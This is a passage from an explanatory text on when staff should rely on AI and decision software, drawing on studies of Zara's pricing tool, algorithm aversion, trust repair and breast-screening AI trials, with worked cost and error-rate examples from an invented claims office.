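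The experiment also provides little evidence about how a dominant senior colleague affects the discussion, because participants did not know each other and appeared only as animal avatars. In a real office, a junior officer might hesitate to contradict a manager who insists that the software can't handle self-employed people. Writing down answers first at least ensures that the officer forms an opinion before hearing the manager's. The chair could also ask junior staff to speak first and anyone who proposes a rule to point to the cases that support it. These are sensible precautions, but the experiment did not test them.

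### Turning cases into a rule

People can study good examples and still learn the wrong lesson from them. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) gave online workers questions about short Wikipedia passages, which they could answer themselves or leave to an AI. The researchers simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others, so there was a clear rule to learn.

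One group of 50 workers first studied nine examples. For each one, they answered the question, then saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether they should have relied on it. Next they saw two contrasting examples and some words typical of the topic, to help them judge how widely the lesson applied. Finally, they wrote a rule in their own words, which they could consult during the test.

Only 25 of the 50 workers wrote accurate rules. Others wrote rules that had little to do with the topic or were too broad, for example that the AI was good at "people" when it was good only at musicians. The workers with accurate rules scored about nine points higher out of 100 than the rest. They may have been more capable to begin with, so we can't credit the whole difference to the rules. Even these workers often let the AI answer when, by their own rules, they should not have.

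On average, the taught group scored about the same as a group that received no teaching (58.2 and 57.6). The untaught workers had an advantage, because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it and the taught workers could not. Still, the result suggests that an organisation shouldn't assume that showing staff well-chosen cases has taught them the right lesson.

The contrasting examples seem to have helped. Only 14 of 50 workers wrote accurate rules when the researchers used a different teaching method that highlighted important words but did not show contrasting examples or describe the topic. A review meeting could provide this contrast by showing each software error beside a similar claim that the software got right. An officer who sees two claims from self-employed people, one with steady earnings and one without, is less likely to conclude that the software fails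 on self-employment.

In later work, the researchers used a program, rather than the participants themselves, to find groups of similar cases in which people relied on an AI too much or too little (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*). A language model described each group in words, and participants learned the resulting rules before they started work. This training raised accuracy by 5.2%, compared with no training, when people looked for traffic lights in unclear road images. It made no difference when they answered multiple-choice questions, and showing them recommendations during the task without the training made their results worse. Written rules can therefore help, but an organisation would have to test them on its own task.

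At the invented office's meeting, one officer remembers a family with a regular income whose payment was badly wrong, and wants to keep checking everything. The chair shows what checking has achieved over the four weeks, valuing each error caught or introduced at £200.

| | Irregular income | Regular income |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of re-checks | £1,200 | £10,800 |
| Loss prevented by correcting the software | £7,000 | £5,800 |
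| Loss caused by wrongly changing correct decisions | £400 | £3,600 |
| Net result | £5,400 gain | £8,600 loss |

The officer's example is real, and staff at the meeting should ask whether a family like that could be recognised in advance. If some regular claims could lead to losses much larger than £200, those claims might need a separate check. But one bad error does not justify re-checking 3,600 claims that the software nearly always gets right.

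The officers agree to check only claims with irregular income, comparing the income figure with the claimant's payslips. They will accept the software's answer on the rest, apart from a few that the office will continue to check at random. They chose payslips because of the claim on which the officer and the software had agreed but were both wrong. The officer had used the same averaged income as the software and so repeated its mistake.

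To test whether everyone has understood the rule, the chair gives the officers ten new claims and asks which they would check. She also puts the rule in writing and has the manager sign it. If an officer later accepts a wrong decision on a regular claim, she can then show that she followed the office's policy, which may help if she was checking mainly because she feared blame. Where the law requires a person to consider every claim, officers would still have to read the regular ones.

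### Acting on the results

The office reports the earnings fault to the software's supplier and includes the 28 claims that revealed it. The supplier can use these claims to reproduce and correct the fault, which it couldn't do from a complaint that the software is unreliable. The office sends the wrong and outdated figures to the team that maintains the records, because changing the software's calculation wouldn't fix them.

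If the adjudicator spends ten minutes on each of the 144 claims and the twenty officers attend for an hour, the review costs £1,320 in wages. The new rule leaves the office about £2,150 a week better off than checking everything, so the review pays for itself in the first week. An office with fewer claims or no clear pattern in its errors might not recover the cost as easily.

At the next meeting, the chair reports whether the supplier has corrected the fault, whether officers are following the rule and what the new errors look like. Without this follow-up, staff may discuss the same problems repeatedly, as the Leeds radiologists did before 2011. After the relaunch, the Leeds department used recurring themes to plan teaching and produce training material. But Koo and Smith measured attendance and submissions, and did not show that radiologists later made fewer errors.

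Some evidence suggests that teams improve as they gain experience with an AI. In the quiz tournaments, the share of wrong answers on questions that players and AIs tackled together fell from 28% to 18% over successive rounds. The players may have learned which AIs to believe, but they may also have become used to the format, and the knockout rounds at the end may have removed weaker teams. Gor and colleagues had no comparison group that could separate these explanations.

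Correcting a fault can make the office's own rule out of date. If the supplier eliminates the earnings fault, the software's error rate on claims with irregular income might fall from 11% to about 2.2%. Checking these claims would then prevent £352 of losses a week at a cost of £300. Officers would also wrongly change about one correct decision a fortnight, costing another £98 a week, so the check would lose £46 a week overall. They would need to adjudicate a new set of claims before dropping the check, because the supplier might have only partly fixed the fault or introduced another.

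## Other ways to rebuild reliance

A shared error review requires someone who can establish the right answer to each case, which isn't possible for some decisions. If a shop halves the price of a shirt and sells out, no record shows how many it would have sold at the old price. Organisations can also rebuild reliance by giving staff feedback on results, letting them change or contribute to the system's output, telling them more about each case, or apologising when the system fails. Some of these methods can make staff more accepting of a system without improving any decisions.

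### Feedback on results at Zara

The fashion retailer Zara ends each season with a clearance sale that usually lasts 10 to 12 weeks. One manager per country sets the prices, normally every week. Before Zara had pricing software, managers worked from reports on stock and sales. They usually cut a price if the stock was selling too slowly to run out by the end of the sale. They also cut prices to merge groups of products at a single price, because company rules then kept those products at the same price, which left fewer prices to set.

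Managers usually aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock, but selling more doesn't always bring in more money. Suppose a country has 100 shirts that normally cost €20. Selling 60 at full price brings in €1,200, while selling all 100 at half price brings in only €1,000.

In 2008 Zara tested software that forecast demand and recommended the prices expected to earn the most. Caro and Gallien (2011) report that it raised clearance revenue by about 6% in the Belgian and Irish stores that took part. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) puts the gain at 5.8% and follows seven later sales, as Zara introduced the software in other countries.

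Zara expected managers to follow the software's price recommendations because their incentives were tied to revenue, but many did not. In the winter 2010 sale, managers for countries where Zara owned the stores had to use the software but could override it, and they accepted 61.0% of the recommended prices. Managers for franchise countries did not have to use it, and they accepted 46.4%.

Most of the overrides were price cuts. The median recommendation was to leave a price alone, while managers' median cut was 19.9%. Each extra week the stock would take to sell made an override about one percentage point more likely. Own-store managers also overrode more when they had more prices to set, whereas franchise managers overrode slightly less, perhaps because they were glad to leave the work to the software. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that managers were still following their old rule.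 The software's screen may have encouraged this, because Zara had modelled it on the old reports and it still displayed stock and sales prominently.

In summer 2011 Zara added a revenue measure to the screen. It showed clearance revenue as a percentage of what the opening stock would have earned at regular prices. In the shirt example, keeping the price scores 60 and halving it scores 50. The measure had no significant effect on how often franchise managers followed the software.

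A year later, Zara added each manager's score from the same week of the previous year. Adherence among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to own-store managers. A score of 60 may mean little by itself, but a manager who scored 52 last year can see the improvement.

The change was largest among the franchise managers who had followed the software least. Adherence rose by 15.3 points in the lowest quarter of managers and fell by 4.7 in the highest. Some of this may have happened anyway, since managers with an unusually low figure one season often have a more typical one the next.

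Zara made each change everywhere at once, so there was no randomised comparison group, and own-store managers were an imperfect substitute. They had helped to improve the screen, and UCLA Anderson Review reports that they had begun to consider the revenue measure before it appeared there. If the changes influenced them too, the comparison understates the effect. But anything else that affected only franchises in 2012 could have exaggerated it.

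It is harder to say whether the managers' decisions improved. The revenue measure was higher overall in winter 2013 than in winter 2010, and the pilot gives good reason to think the software's prices were better on average. But much else in fashion can change in three years, and none of these figures shows that a particular override was a mistake. A manager who knew about a local holiday, for example, might have been right to ignore the software. Even after both changes, average adherence remained below 70%.

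This kind of feedback shows managers how their own prices did, but not how the prices they rejected would have done. A manager could override the software all season, score well because the clothes were popular, and conclude that overriding works. To test that, Zara would have to use the software's prices in some places and the managers' in others, as it did in the pilot.

### Letting people adjust the answer

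Zara's managers could already change any price. Where staff can only accept or reject a system's answer, a little control over that answer can make them much more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how high school students had ranked on a maths test, and paid them more for more accurate predictions. Participants could use a statistical model, but they knew its predictions were wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average.

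In two experiments, people seemed to want some control over a model's predictions but to care little about how much. In the laboratory, 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, and 76% chose it when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points. A later online experiment also tested a smaller adjustment. There, 47% chose the model when they could not change its predictions, compared with 71% when they could change them by up to 10 points and 68% when they could change them by up to 2.

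Dietvorst and colleagues also found this effect when the predictions came from another person rather than a machine. Letting participants adjust the predictions raised the share who accepted them from 21% to 41%.

A third experiment helps show whether the adjustments were any good. Participants made ten predictions using a method the researchers assigned, learned how they had done, and then chose a method for ten more.

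| Method chosen for the second ten predictions | Average error in percentile points |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 points | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model, adjusted without limit | 20.25 |
| Participant's own predictions | 24.50 |

The difference between the model alone and the model with small adjustments was not statistically significant. Participants chose their own method, and the more capable ones may have preferred some methods over others. But in the first ten predictions, when methods were assigned at random, people who could adjust the model without limit did significantly worse than the model alone.

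Offering people control therefore helped because it persuaded them to use the model's predictions instead of their own, which were much worse. Their changes did not improve the model's predictions. If the model were less accurate than its users, the same offer would lead them to make worse decisions and feel more satisfied with them.

The participants were not professional forecasters, and they had the same information about each student as the model did. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that tight limits may do harm when people know something important that the model does not. In the invented claims office, the software might underpay a claimant by £150 because it has averaged their earnings. An officer who could adjust the payment by only £10 could not correct the error.

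Nor does this method necessarily reduce duplicated work. An officer might recalculate the whole payment to decide whether to move it by £5.

### Using workers' own forecasts

Staff can also contribute before the system gives its answer. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* describes an experiment at a company that runs drinks vending machines around Tokyo. Each week, an algorithm recommended which drinks to put in each machine and then updated its estimates from the sales. The algorithm increased revenue in simulations. According to HKUST (2023), a university summary of the research, it didn't do so in the field because workers on average didn't follow its advice.

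Kawaguchi also asked workers to predict how well new drinks would sell, and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting point. This made them slightly more willing to follow it. An earlier summary, HKUST (2022), reports that high-performing workers were more likely than others to ignore the ordinary advice, but more likely to follow advice that included their forecasts. This may be because the best workers had the most knowledge to contribute and the least patience with a program that didn't use it.

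Adherence could rise here without workers changing what they stock. Suppose a worker plans to stock a new green tea, but the algorithm would have recommended coffee. She predicts that the tea will sell well, and the algorithm takes her prediction into account and recommends the tea. She now counts as following the algorithm, although she stocks what she would have stocked anyway. The company would have to compare sales to learn whether her forecast helped. Since the experiment as a whole did not raise revenue, the small rise in adherence is weak evidence of better decisions.

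The workers themselves said they ignored the advice because following it meant extra work. Asking them for forecasts doesn't reduce the physical work of moving drinks, and it gives them one more thing to do.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Feedback and control affect how staff regard a system in general, while explanations and confidence scores are meant to help them decide individual cases.

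Explanations can only help if people examine them. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* cites earlier findings that people agreed with a wrong AI just as readily when they were given an explanation. Some researchers attributed this to fixed habits of thought, but the paper argues that people choose whether to engage with an explanation, and it identifies situations in which explanations reduce over-reliance.

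If people choose whether to check an explanation, the effort of checking it matters. Suppose the claims software displays the line "monthly income: yearly earnings divided by 12". An officer with the claimant's payslips can see within seconds that this is wrong for someone who earns most of their money in December. If the software instead displayed two pages of arithmetic, she might find it easier to recalculate the payment, or she might feel reassured by the length. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* warns that explanations can distract people from what matters or increase misplaced confidence.

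A confidence score takes less time to read, but it must separate good answers from bad ones. If the claims software displayed "98% confident" on every claim, the score would be correct on average but would not help officers decide which claims to check. If it displayed 99% on regular claims and 89% on those with irregular income, officers would know to check the second group more closely. However, a score can be high for the same reason that the answer is wrong. Software that treats average earnings as the correct figure has no basis for lowering its score when it uses them.

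People may also respond too weakly to accurate information about a system. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. After seeing a summary of the results, participants bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, and received 50 cents whenever it succeeded.

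| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a 50-cent reward at that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| Three | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| Five | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is based on the assumption that the tool would keep succeeding at the same rate. On that assumption, participants bid too little for every version and undervalued the best one most. But they had reasons to be cautious, because they had to write the tool's instructions themselves, which took effort and might have lowered its chance of success.

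Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complicated ones, but the average bids, 23 and 25 cents respectively, did not differ significantly. They suggest that people may not mind a tool that fails in strange places if they can see clearly where it fails. If so, it would be better to tell staff which cases a system gets wrong than to give them a single accuracy figure, but the experiment did not test this.

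### Deciding before seeing the answer

Some designs try to make people think before they accept an answer. In one online experiment, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended an answer and explained it, but was wrong about the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

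Some participants saw the recommendation immediately. Others saw it only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. The table shows the share who found the right ingredient.

| What participants saw | When the AI was wrong | On all meals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Recommendation immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Recommendation after deciding, waiting or clicking | 27% | 57% |

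The delays reduced over-reliance. When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time if its answer was delayed, compared with 64% if they saw it immediately. But those who had a delay still did far worse on those meals than people who had no AI. The three kinds of delay did not differ significantly, so the results don't show that deciding first works better than the other two. Some of those who saw the answer immediately also saw a confidence score whenever the AI was unsure, but this made no significant difference.

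The delays also seem to have increased under-reliance. People who experienced them did 19 points better on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, which alone should have raised their overall score by nearly five points. It rose by only one, so they must have done about five points worse on the meals where the AI was right. This is a rough calculation from adjusted averages, but it fits the student experiments with the soldier detector, where people who answered first tended to rely on the aid too little.

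At work, having staff decide before they see the software's answer has another drawback, because they must do the task themselves. If the claims office required this for every claim, it would be ordering officers to duplicate the work. It could reasonably require it for claims with irregular income, where an independent opinion is worth more. A hospital could do the same where radiologists know a patient's history and the AI does not.

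### Apologies and promises

After a system fails, the people responsible for it can apologise or program it to do so. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists possible parts of an apology, including expressing regret, explaining the failure, accepting responsibility, offering to repair the damage and promising that it won't happen again. It cites earlier studies in which a machine's expression of regret helped restore trust. *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* cites research suggesting that people may recover trust more easily if they learn why a machine failed.

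The explanation people need depends on what they think went wrong. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* separates damage caused by inability from damage caused by dishonesty or neglect. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* argues that an algorithm's errors usually show a lack of competence, so an explanation should set out the system's limits rather than acknowledge the error in general terms. In the claims office, officers would want to know that the software averages earnings and which claims this affects. But if the supplier had known about the fault for months and kept quiet, they would also have a complaint about the supplier that explaining the calculation could not resolve.

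Trust may be slow to return even after a good explanation. According to *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, people often start with fairly high trust, but a failure can reduce it to below its initial level and leave them worried about further harm. Officers who keep checking after a fault is gone may simply need more time.

Trust can return when it shouldn't, which is the larger problem. *Verbal or Written?* defines trust repair as activity meant to make people's beliefs and intentions about the other party more positive. By that definition, a repair can succeed even if the system keeps making the same errors.

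Suppose the supplier of the claims software sends two offices the same apology and tells both that it has corrected the earnings fault. The correction works in one office, but somebody in the other has installed the wrong version, so the fault remains. The officers' trust will probably recover by about the same amount in both places because they have read the same message. You therefore can't tell from their confidence which version they have.

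If both offices then stop checking claims with irregular income, the one with the working correction saves about £46 a week, while the other loses about £1,370 because the check was still catching errors.

A specific account of the repair is more useful than an apology. The supplier could state the date of the change, the claims it affects and how the new version handles the 28 claims that revealed the fault. Officers could then trust the software more on the affected claims from that date, while staying just as careful about wrong or outdated records, which the supplier has not corrected. A correction that works on the 28 known claims might still fail on new ones, so the office should also adjudicate some new claims.

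A promise is more credible if the office can enforce it. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* mentions contracts and outside certification as safeguards that reduce the risk people see in relying on someone. A supplier that agrees to pay for errors has a reason to prevent them, but a program's message that "this will not happen again" creates no such incentive.

### Matching the method to the cause

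An office that wants staff to rely on a system more should first find out why they don't.

| Cause of distrust | Method most likely to help | How the method can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Staff do not know which cases the system gets wrong | Shared error review, with warnings on the weaker kinds of case | Staff overlook errors in cases that carry no warning |
| Staff feel they have lost control | Adjustable output, or a chance to contribute forecasts | Acceptance rises but decisions get no better |
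| Staff never learn how their decisions turned out | Results shown beside a comparison they understand | Staff credit their own choices for a good season |
| The system had a fault that the supplier has since corrected | A dated account of the correction, with results from new cases | Staff rely on the announcement before anyone has tested the correction |

Choosing a remedy that addresses why staff don't rely on a system can save an organisation from spending money on one that won't work. More control would probably have done little for Zara's managers, who could already override every price. They needed a reason to stop judging themselves by unsold stock. An apology would not help an officer who has never seen the software fail and recalculates claims because she has to sign them. If vending workers ignore good advice because it means carrying more drinks, the company could try giving them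 more time for each machine.

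## How much observed performance justifies dropping a check

Staff can safely stop checking a kind of case once the checks cost more than they save. In the invented claims office, re-checking saves money only where the software is wrong on more than 1.875% of claims. It is wrong on 1% of regular claims, so the office should drop the check on those. A real office would have to estimate this error rate from claims whose right answers it had established. The estimate could be wrong if it relied on too few claims or on figures that measure something other than errors.

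### What a performance record needs

The record should consist of adjudicated cases from the place where staff use the system, because the same software can behave differently elsewhere. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an AI system from Google, which employed some of the researchers. On 115,973 British mammograms from 2015 and 2016, the AI would have recalled 6.5% of women for further tests, compared with 5.5% for the first human reader. At two London screening services in 2023, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3% respectively.

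The AI's flag rate also varied by scanner. In the older data, it flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one from the same manufacturer.

The record should also give separate error rates for each kind of case. Of the 95 cancers in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, 15 were missed by at least one human first reader and eight by the AI. Fifteen of the 95 were lobular cancers, which begin in the milk-producing glands. People missed six of these, and the AI missed two. This suggests that radiologists might gain most from the AI's help with lobular cancers. The totals don't show that the AI was better than a typical radiologist, because several people read each case and a miss by any of them counted.

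An error rate counts a £5 underpayment and a lost month's rent equally, so officers need to record severity separately. If they write down what each error would have cost the claimant, the office can see whether its £200 average includes a few ruinous mistakes.

Finally, the office needs to know how often staff err without the system. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% to 72% in the German screening programme between 2011 and 2016, even with two radiologists reading each mammogram. An AI that missed a quarter of cancers might sound unacceptable to someone who didn't know those rates.

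### Vendor figures, complaints and agreement

A vendor's accuracy figure depends on the cases in the vendor's test. If the vendor of the claims software tested it on a caseload where 2% of claimants had irregular incomes, the vendor could truthfully advertise an error rate of 1.2%. The same software would have an error rate of 6% in an office where half the claimants had irregular incomes.

Real results also vary widely. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) combined 14 studies covering 1.2 million examinations. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues measured how often an AI gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen woman with cancer than to one without (guessing would score 0.5). The average was 0.89, but they estimate that a new study could plausibly find anything from 0.73 to 0.96. They conclude that a screening programme cannot assume the average will apply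 to it and should test the AI locally first.

A low complaint count is even weaker evidence. If the software makes nine errors a week on regular claims, half of them overpayments that nobody reports, and one in ten underpaid people complains, the office will receive about one complaint every two weeks. It might mistake that for excellent performance.

In medicine, an error may not surface for years, and may be hard to recognise when it does. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined 119 interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between one screening and the next. Radiologists who looked again at the earlier mammograms found visible signs of cancer in 37. The other 82 women also had cancer after a clear result, but their mammograms showed nothing that a reader should have seen.

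High agreement between staff and the system proves little when most cases have the same answer. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* covers 315,395 English women attending a repeat screening. The first reader recalled 3.90% and the second 3.61%. Two readers who recalled women at random at those rates would agree about 93% of the time. A program that never recalled anyone would agree with the first reader 96.1% of the time and find no cancers.

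### How many claims are enough

Suppose the office adjudicates n regular claims and finds no errors. If the software's true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The office can set aside any error rate that would make the run very unlikely, say less than 5%. The highest rate it cannot set aside is called the 95% upper bound, and it solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

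After 160 clean claims, the upper bound is 3 ÷ 160, or 1.875%, which just reaches the threshold for dropping the check. An office that follows this test will drop a worthwhile check no more than about one time in 20.

But good software often fails the test. A system with a true error rate of 1% has a 20% chance of processing 160 claims without an error (0.99¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.20), so about four times in five the office would keep a check it should drop.

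A larger test can allow some errors. If the adjudicator finds eight errors in 800 claims, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.8%, and the software passes.

| Regular claims adjudicated | Most errors that still pass | Chance that software with a 1% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0 | 20% |
| 400 | 2 | 24% |
| 800 | 8 | 59% |
| 1,600 | 20 | 87% |

The office handles 1,600 regular claims in less than two weeks. Re-checking a regular claim costs £1.40 more than it saves, so the test would cost about £2,240, plus the adjudicator's time. Dropping the check would then save £1,260 a week.

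The office should choose the number of claims before it starts. If it calculates the bound every Friday and stops at the first pass, a system with too many errors has another chance each week to pass by luck. The calculation also assumes that errors occur independently, but a faulty batch of records could cause forty errors in a day after a month with none.

### When the checks themselves miss errors

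An upper bound of 1.8% for eight errors in 800 claims is correct only if the adjudicator finds every error. If the office relies on ordinary re-checks, which catch four in five errors, finding eight suggests there are about ten in total. The upper bound then rises to 1.8% ÷ 0.8, or about 2.25%, and the software fails.

The office has much more evidence than this if its officers have kept a log. In the four weeks before the error review, they re-checked 3,600 regular claims and found 29 software errors. The upper bound on the rate of errors they could find is about 1.1%. Allowing for errors they missed raises the bound to about 1.4%, which is well below the threshold.

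Those checks cost £10,800. Because the officers recorded the results, their duplicated work is now evidence, and it is good enough to justify stopping.

A simpler method is to compare what the existing check costs with what it saves. Each check costs £3 and each error it finds saves £200, so it must find an error in at least 1.5% of claims to break even. The office can make this comparison without knowing how many errors its officers miss, because a missed error saves nothing.

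The organisation still needs to know how many errors its officers miss to judge whether a better check would pay. If officers caught only one error in five, the 29 they found would imply a true error rate of about 4%. Their present check would be a waste of money, but a £3 check that caught four in five errors would prevent £6.40 of losses per claim.

Adjudicating claims on which the officer and the software agreed can reveal errors that both missed, but the office would need many such claims. The 30 regular claims in its review had no errors, yet the error rate could still be as high as about 10%. It would be quicker to add claims with known errors to the officers' work and count how many they catch, provided the officers know that the office does this and that nobody will use the results to discipline them.

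### Removing checks in stages

An office can gather this evidence without exposing claimants to an untested system by removing its checks gradually.

| Stage | What officers do | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Decide every claim without seeing the software's answer | The software's error rate is close to what the office expected |
| Full checking with a log | See the software's answer, re-check every claim and record the result | The upper bound for some kind of claim falls below the threshold |
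| Targeted checks and a sample | Check claims with irregular income and a random share of the rest | New adjudicated claims show that the supplier has corrected the earnings fault |
| Sample alone | Re-check a random share of all claims | Never, since the sample has to continue |

In a silent trial, the organisation runs the system on live cases but nobody sees or acts on its output. Kelly and colleagues ran one in London with 9,266 mammograms from 12 sites. After about two weeks, the researchers saw how many women the AI was flagging and raised the score required for a flag. Over the next four weeks, it flagged 6.7% of women at one service and 10% at the other. If the AI had already been helping to decide whom to recall, staff would have had hundreds of extra cases to settle in those first two weeks.

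The trial also found that the national screening software could not automatically accept the AI's results. The trial could not show how radiologists would respond to the AI, since they never saw its results. It also provided little evidence about missed cancers, because screening detected cancer in only 73 of the women.

At the full-checking stage, officers do as much work as before, and perhaps more. The office should tell them how long the stage will last and what result would end it. Otherwise, they may reasonably suspect that the log is permanent.

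Before the office drops a check, it should agree a rule for bringing it back, while nobody has a saving to defend. For instance, officers could re-check 100 random regular claims a week and resume full checks on regular claims if they found seven or more errors in a four-week period. If the true error rate stayed at 1%, they would find that many by chance in about one period in 22. If it tripled to 3%, they would do so in 84% of periods.

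This sample costs about £140 a week more than it saves. Sampling 20 claims a week would cut that net cost to £28, but the office would need 20 weeks to collect the same evidence, and the extra errors would keep harming claimants in the meantime. Officers should not choose the sample themselves, because they would tend to pick claims that looked odd, making the error rate seem higher than it is.

### When the record no longer applies

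A performance record covers one version of a system working on particular kinds of case. An update that improves the system overall may not improve it on every kind of case. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares an older and a newer version of one AI. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

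When the claims software changes, the office can first run the new version on old adjudicated claims, because it already knows the answers. It should then go back to checking every claim, and keeping a log, for each type of claim the update affects.

A change in caseload matters less if the office keeps separate error rates for claims with regular and irregular income. Suppose a factory closes and the number of claims with irregular income rises from 100 a week to 300, while the total stays at 1,000. The overall error rate doubles to 4%, but officers still know which claims to check. A new kind of claim is more dangerous, because if claims from delivery app workers begin to appear among the regular ones, the old 1% error rate for regular claims may not apply to them.

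When errors are rare but grave, an agency will usually have to keep the check, because collecting enough cases to justify dropping it can be almost impossible. In the earlier example of removing a child from home, a full check was worthwhile if the system was wrong more than about once in 2,700 cases. To get the upper bound on the error rate that low, an agency would need about 8,000 adjudicated cases without a single error. At 500 cases a year, this would take 16 years, and the supplier would probably have replaced the software several times by then. The agency could pool its results with other agencies', but then it would be relying on cases from elsewhere.

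Sometimes an organisation can find out whether an automated alarm was right only if staff act on it. If a radiologist dismisses an AI's alarm and sends a woman home, nobody performs the biopsy that would show who was right. A record built only from women who had further tests would leave out all these disagreements.

Waiting can fill some of the gap. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* describes a Norwegian study of mammograms that an AI had scored in the riskiest 5% but both radiologists had considered normal. The researchers counted a woman as free of cancer only after two more clear screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up. An organisation can also take further action on a random sample of the cases it would normally leave alone, if doing so costs little and does no harm. A claims office could re-open one refusal in 50, but a child welfare agency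 could not reasonably investigate families at random.

### The MASAI trial in Sweden

Breast screening provides the fullest test of removing a check in a real service. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, and this takes up much of their time. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether an AI could identify which mammograms needed only one reader.

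In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a trial in which software randomly assigned women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up roughly a tenth of the total. Radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 or more, they first looked at the mammogram unmarked and could then see marks on suspicious areas. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read mammograms alone.

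The researchers planned a safety check for when 80,000 women had joined. They required AI-supported screening to detect more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women, and it detected 6.1, so the trial continued. The limit was lenient, because standard reading detected 5.1 per 1,000 and AI-supported screening could have detected two-fifths fewer than that and still passed.

Two later papers report results for all 105,934 women who joined the trial. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers detection and workload, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) covers the cancers that screening missed.

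| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings. They probably saved a smaller share of their reading time, because the readings they skipped were mostly of low-risk mammograms, which tend to be quicker to read.

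The main outcome was interval cancers, which appear between screenings and generally have a worse prognosis. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in these cancers. Like a threshold in the claims office, this limit sets how much extra harm a saving in work could justify. The rate in the AI group was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. Because the upper end was below 20%, AI-supported screening met the criterion, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

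The higher detection rate may also overstate the AI's benefit. Doctors found about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other during screening and the next two years. Random assignment should have made the true numbers similar, so the AI probably helped radiologists find some cancers early that would otherwise have appeared after the trial's follow-up. Some might never have harmed the women, and finding those raises the detection rate but leads to unnecessary treatment.

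MASAI is strong evidence for removing the second reader from lower-risk mammograms when the first reader uses this AI. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test removing the first reader. Sixteen radiologists at one unit did all the reading, using images from one make of scanner, so another hospital would need to check that the AI's scores mean the same thing on its own images.

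### The PRAIM study in Germany

The German PRAIM study covered more varied conditions but offers weaker evidence about cause and effect. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists used scanners from five manufacturers. Some of the researchers were employed by Vara, which makes the AI.

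Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use the AI. The AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal before anyone read them. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one radiologist used the AI and 5.7 when neither did. The recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

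The adjustment made a large difference, since the unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists liked to read the examinations tagged normal in the AI software and then switch to their usual program for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting for who read each examination and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. Several other methods gave similar results, but no correction can fully replace random assignment. Ciurescu and colleagues note that studies without random assignment report larger and more precise gains from AI, as one would expect if differences between the groups were inflating them.

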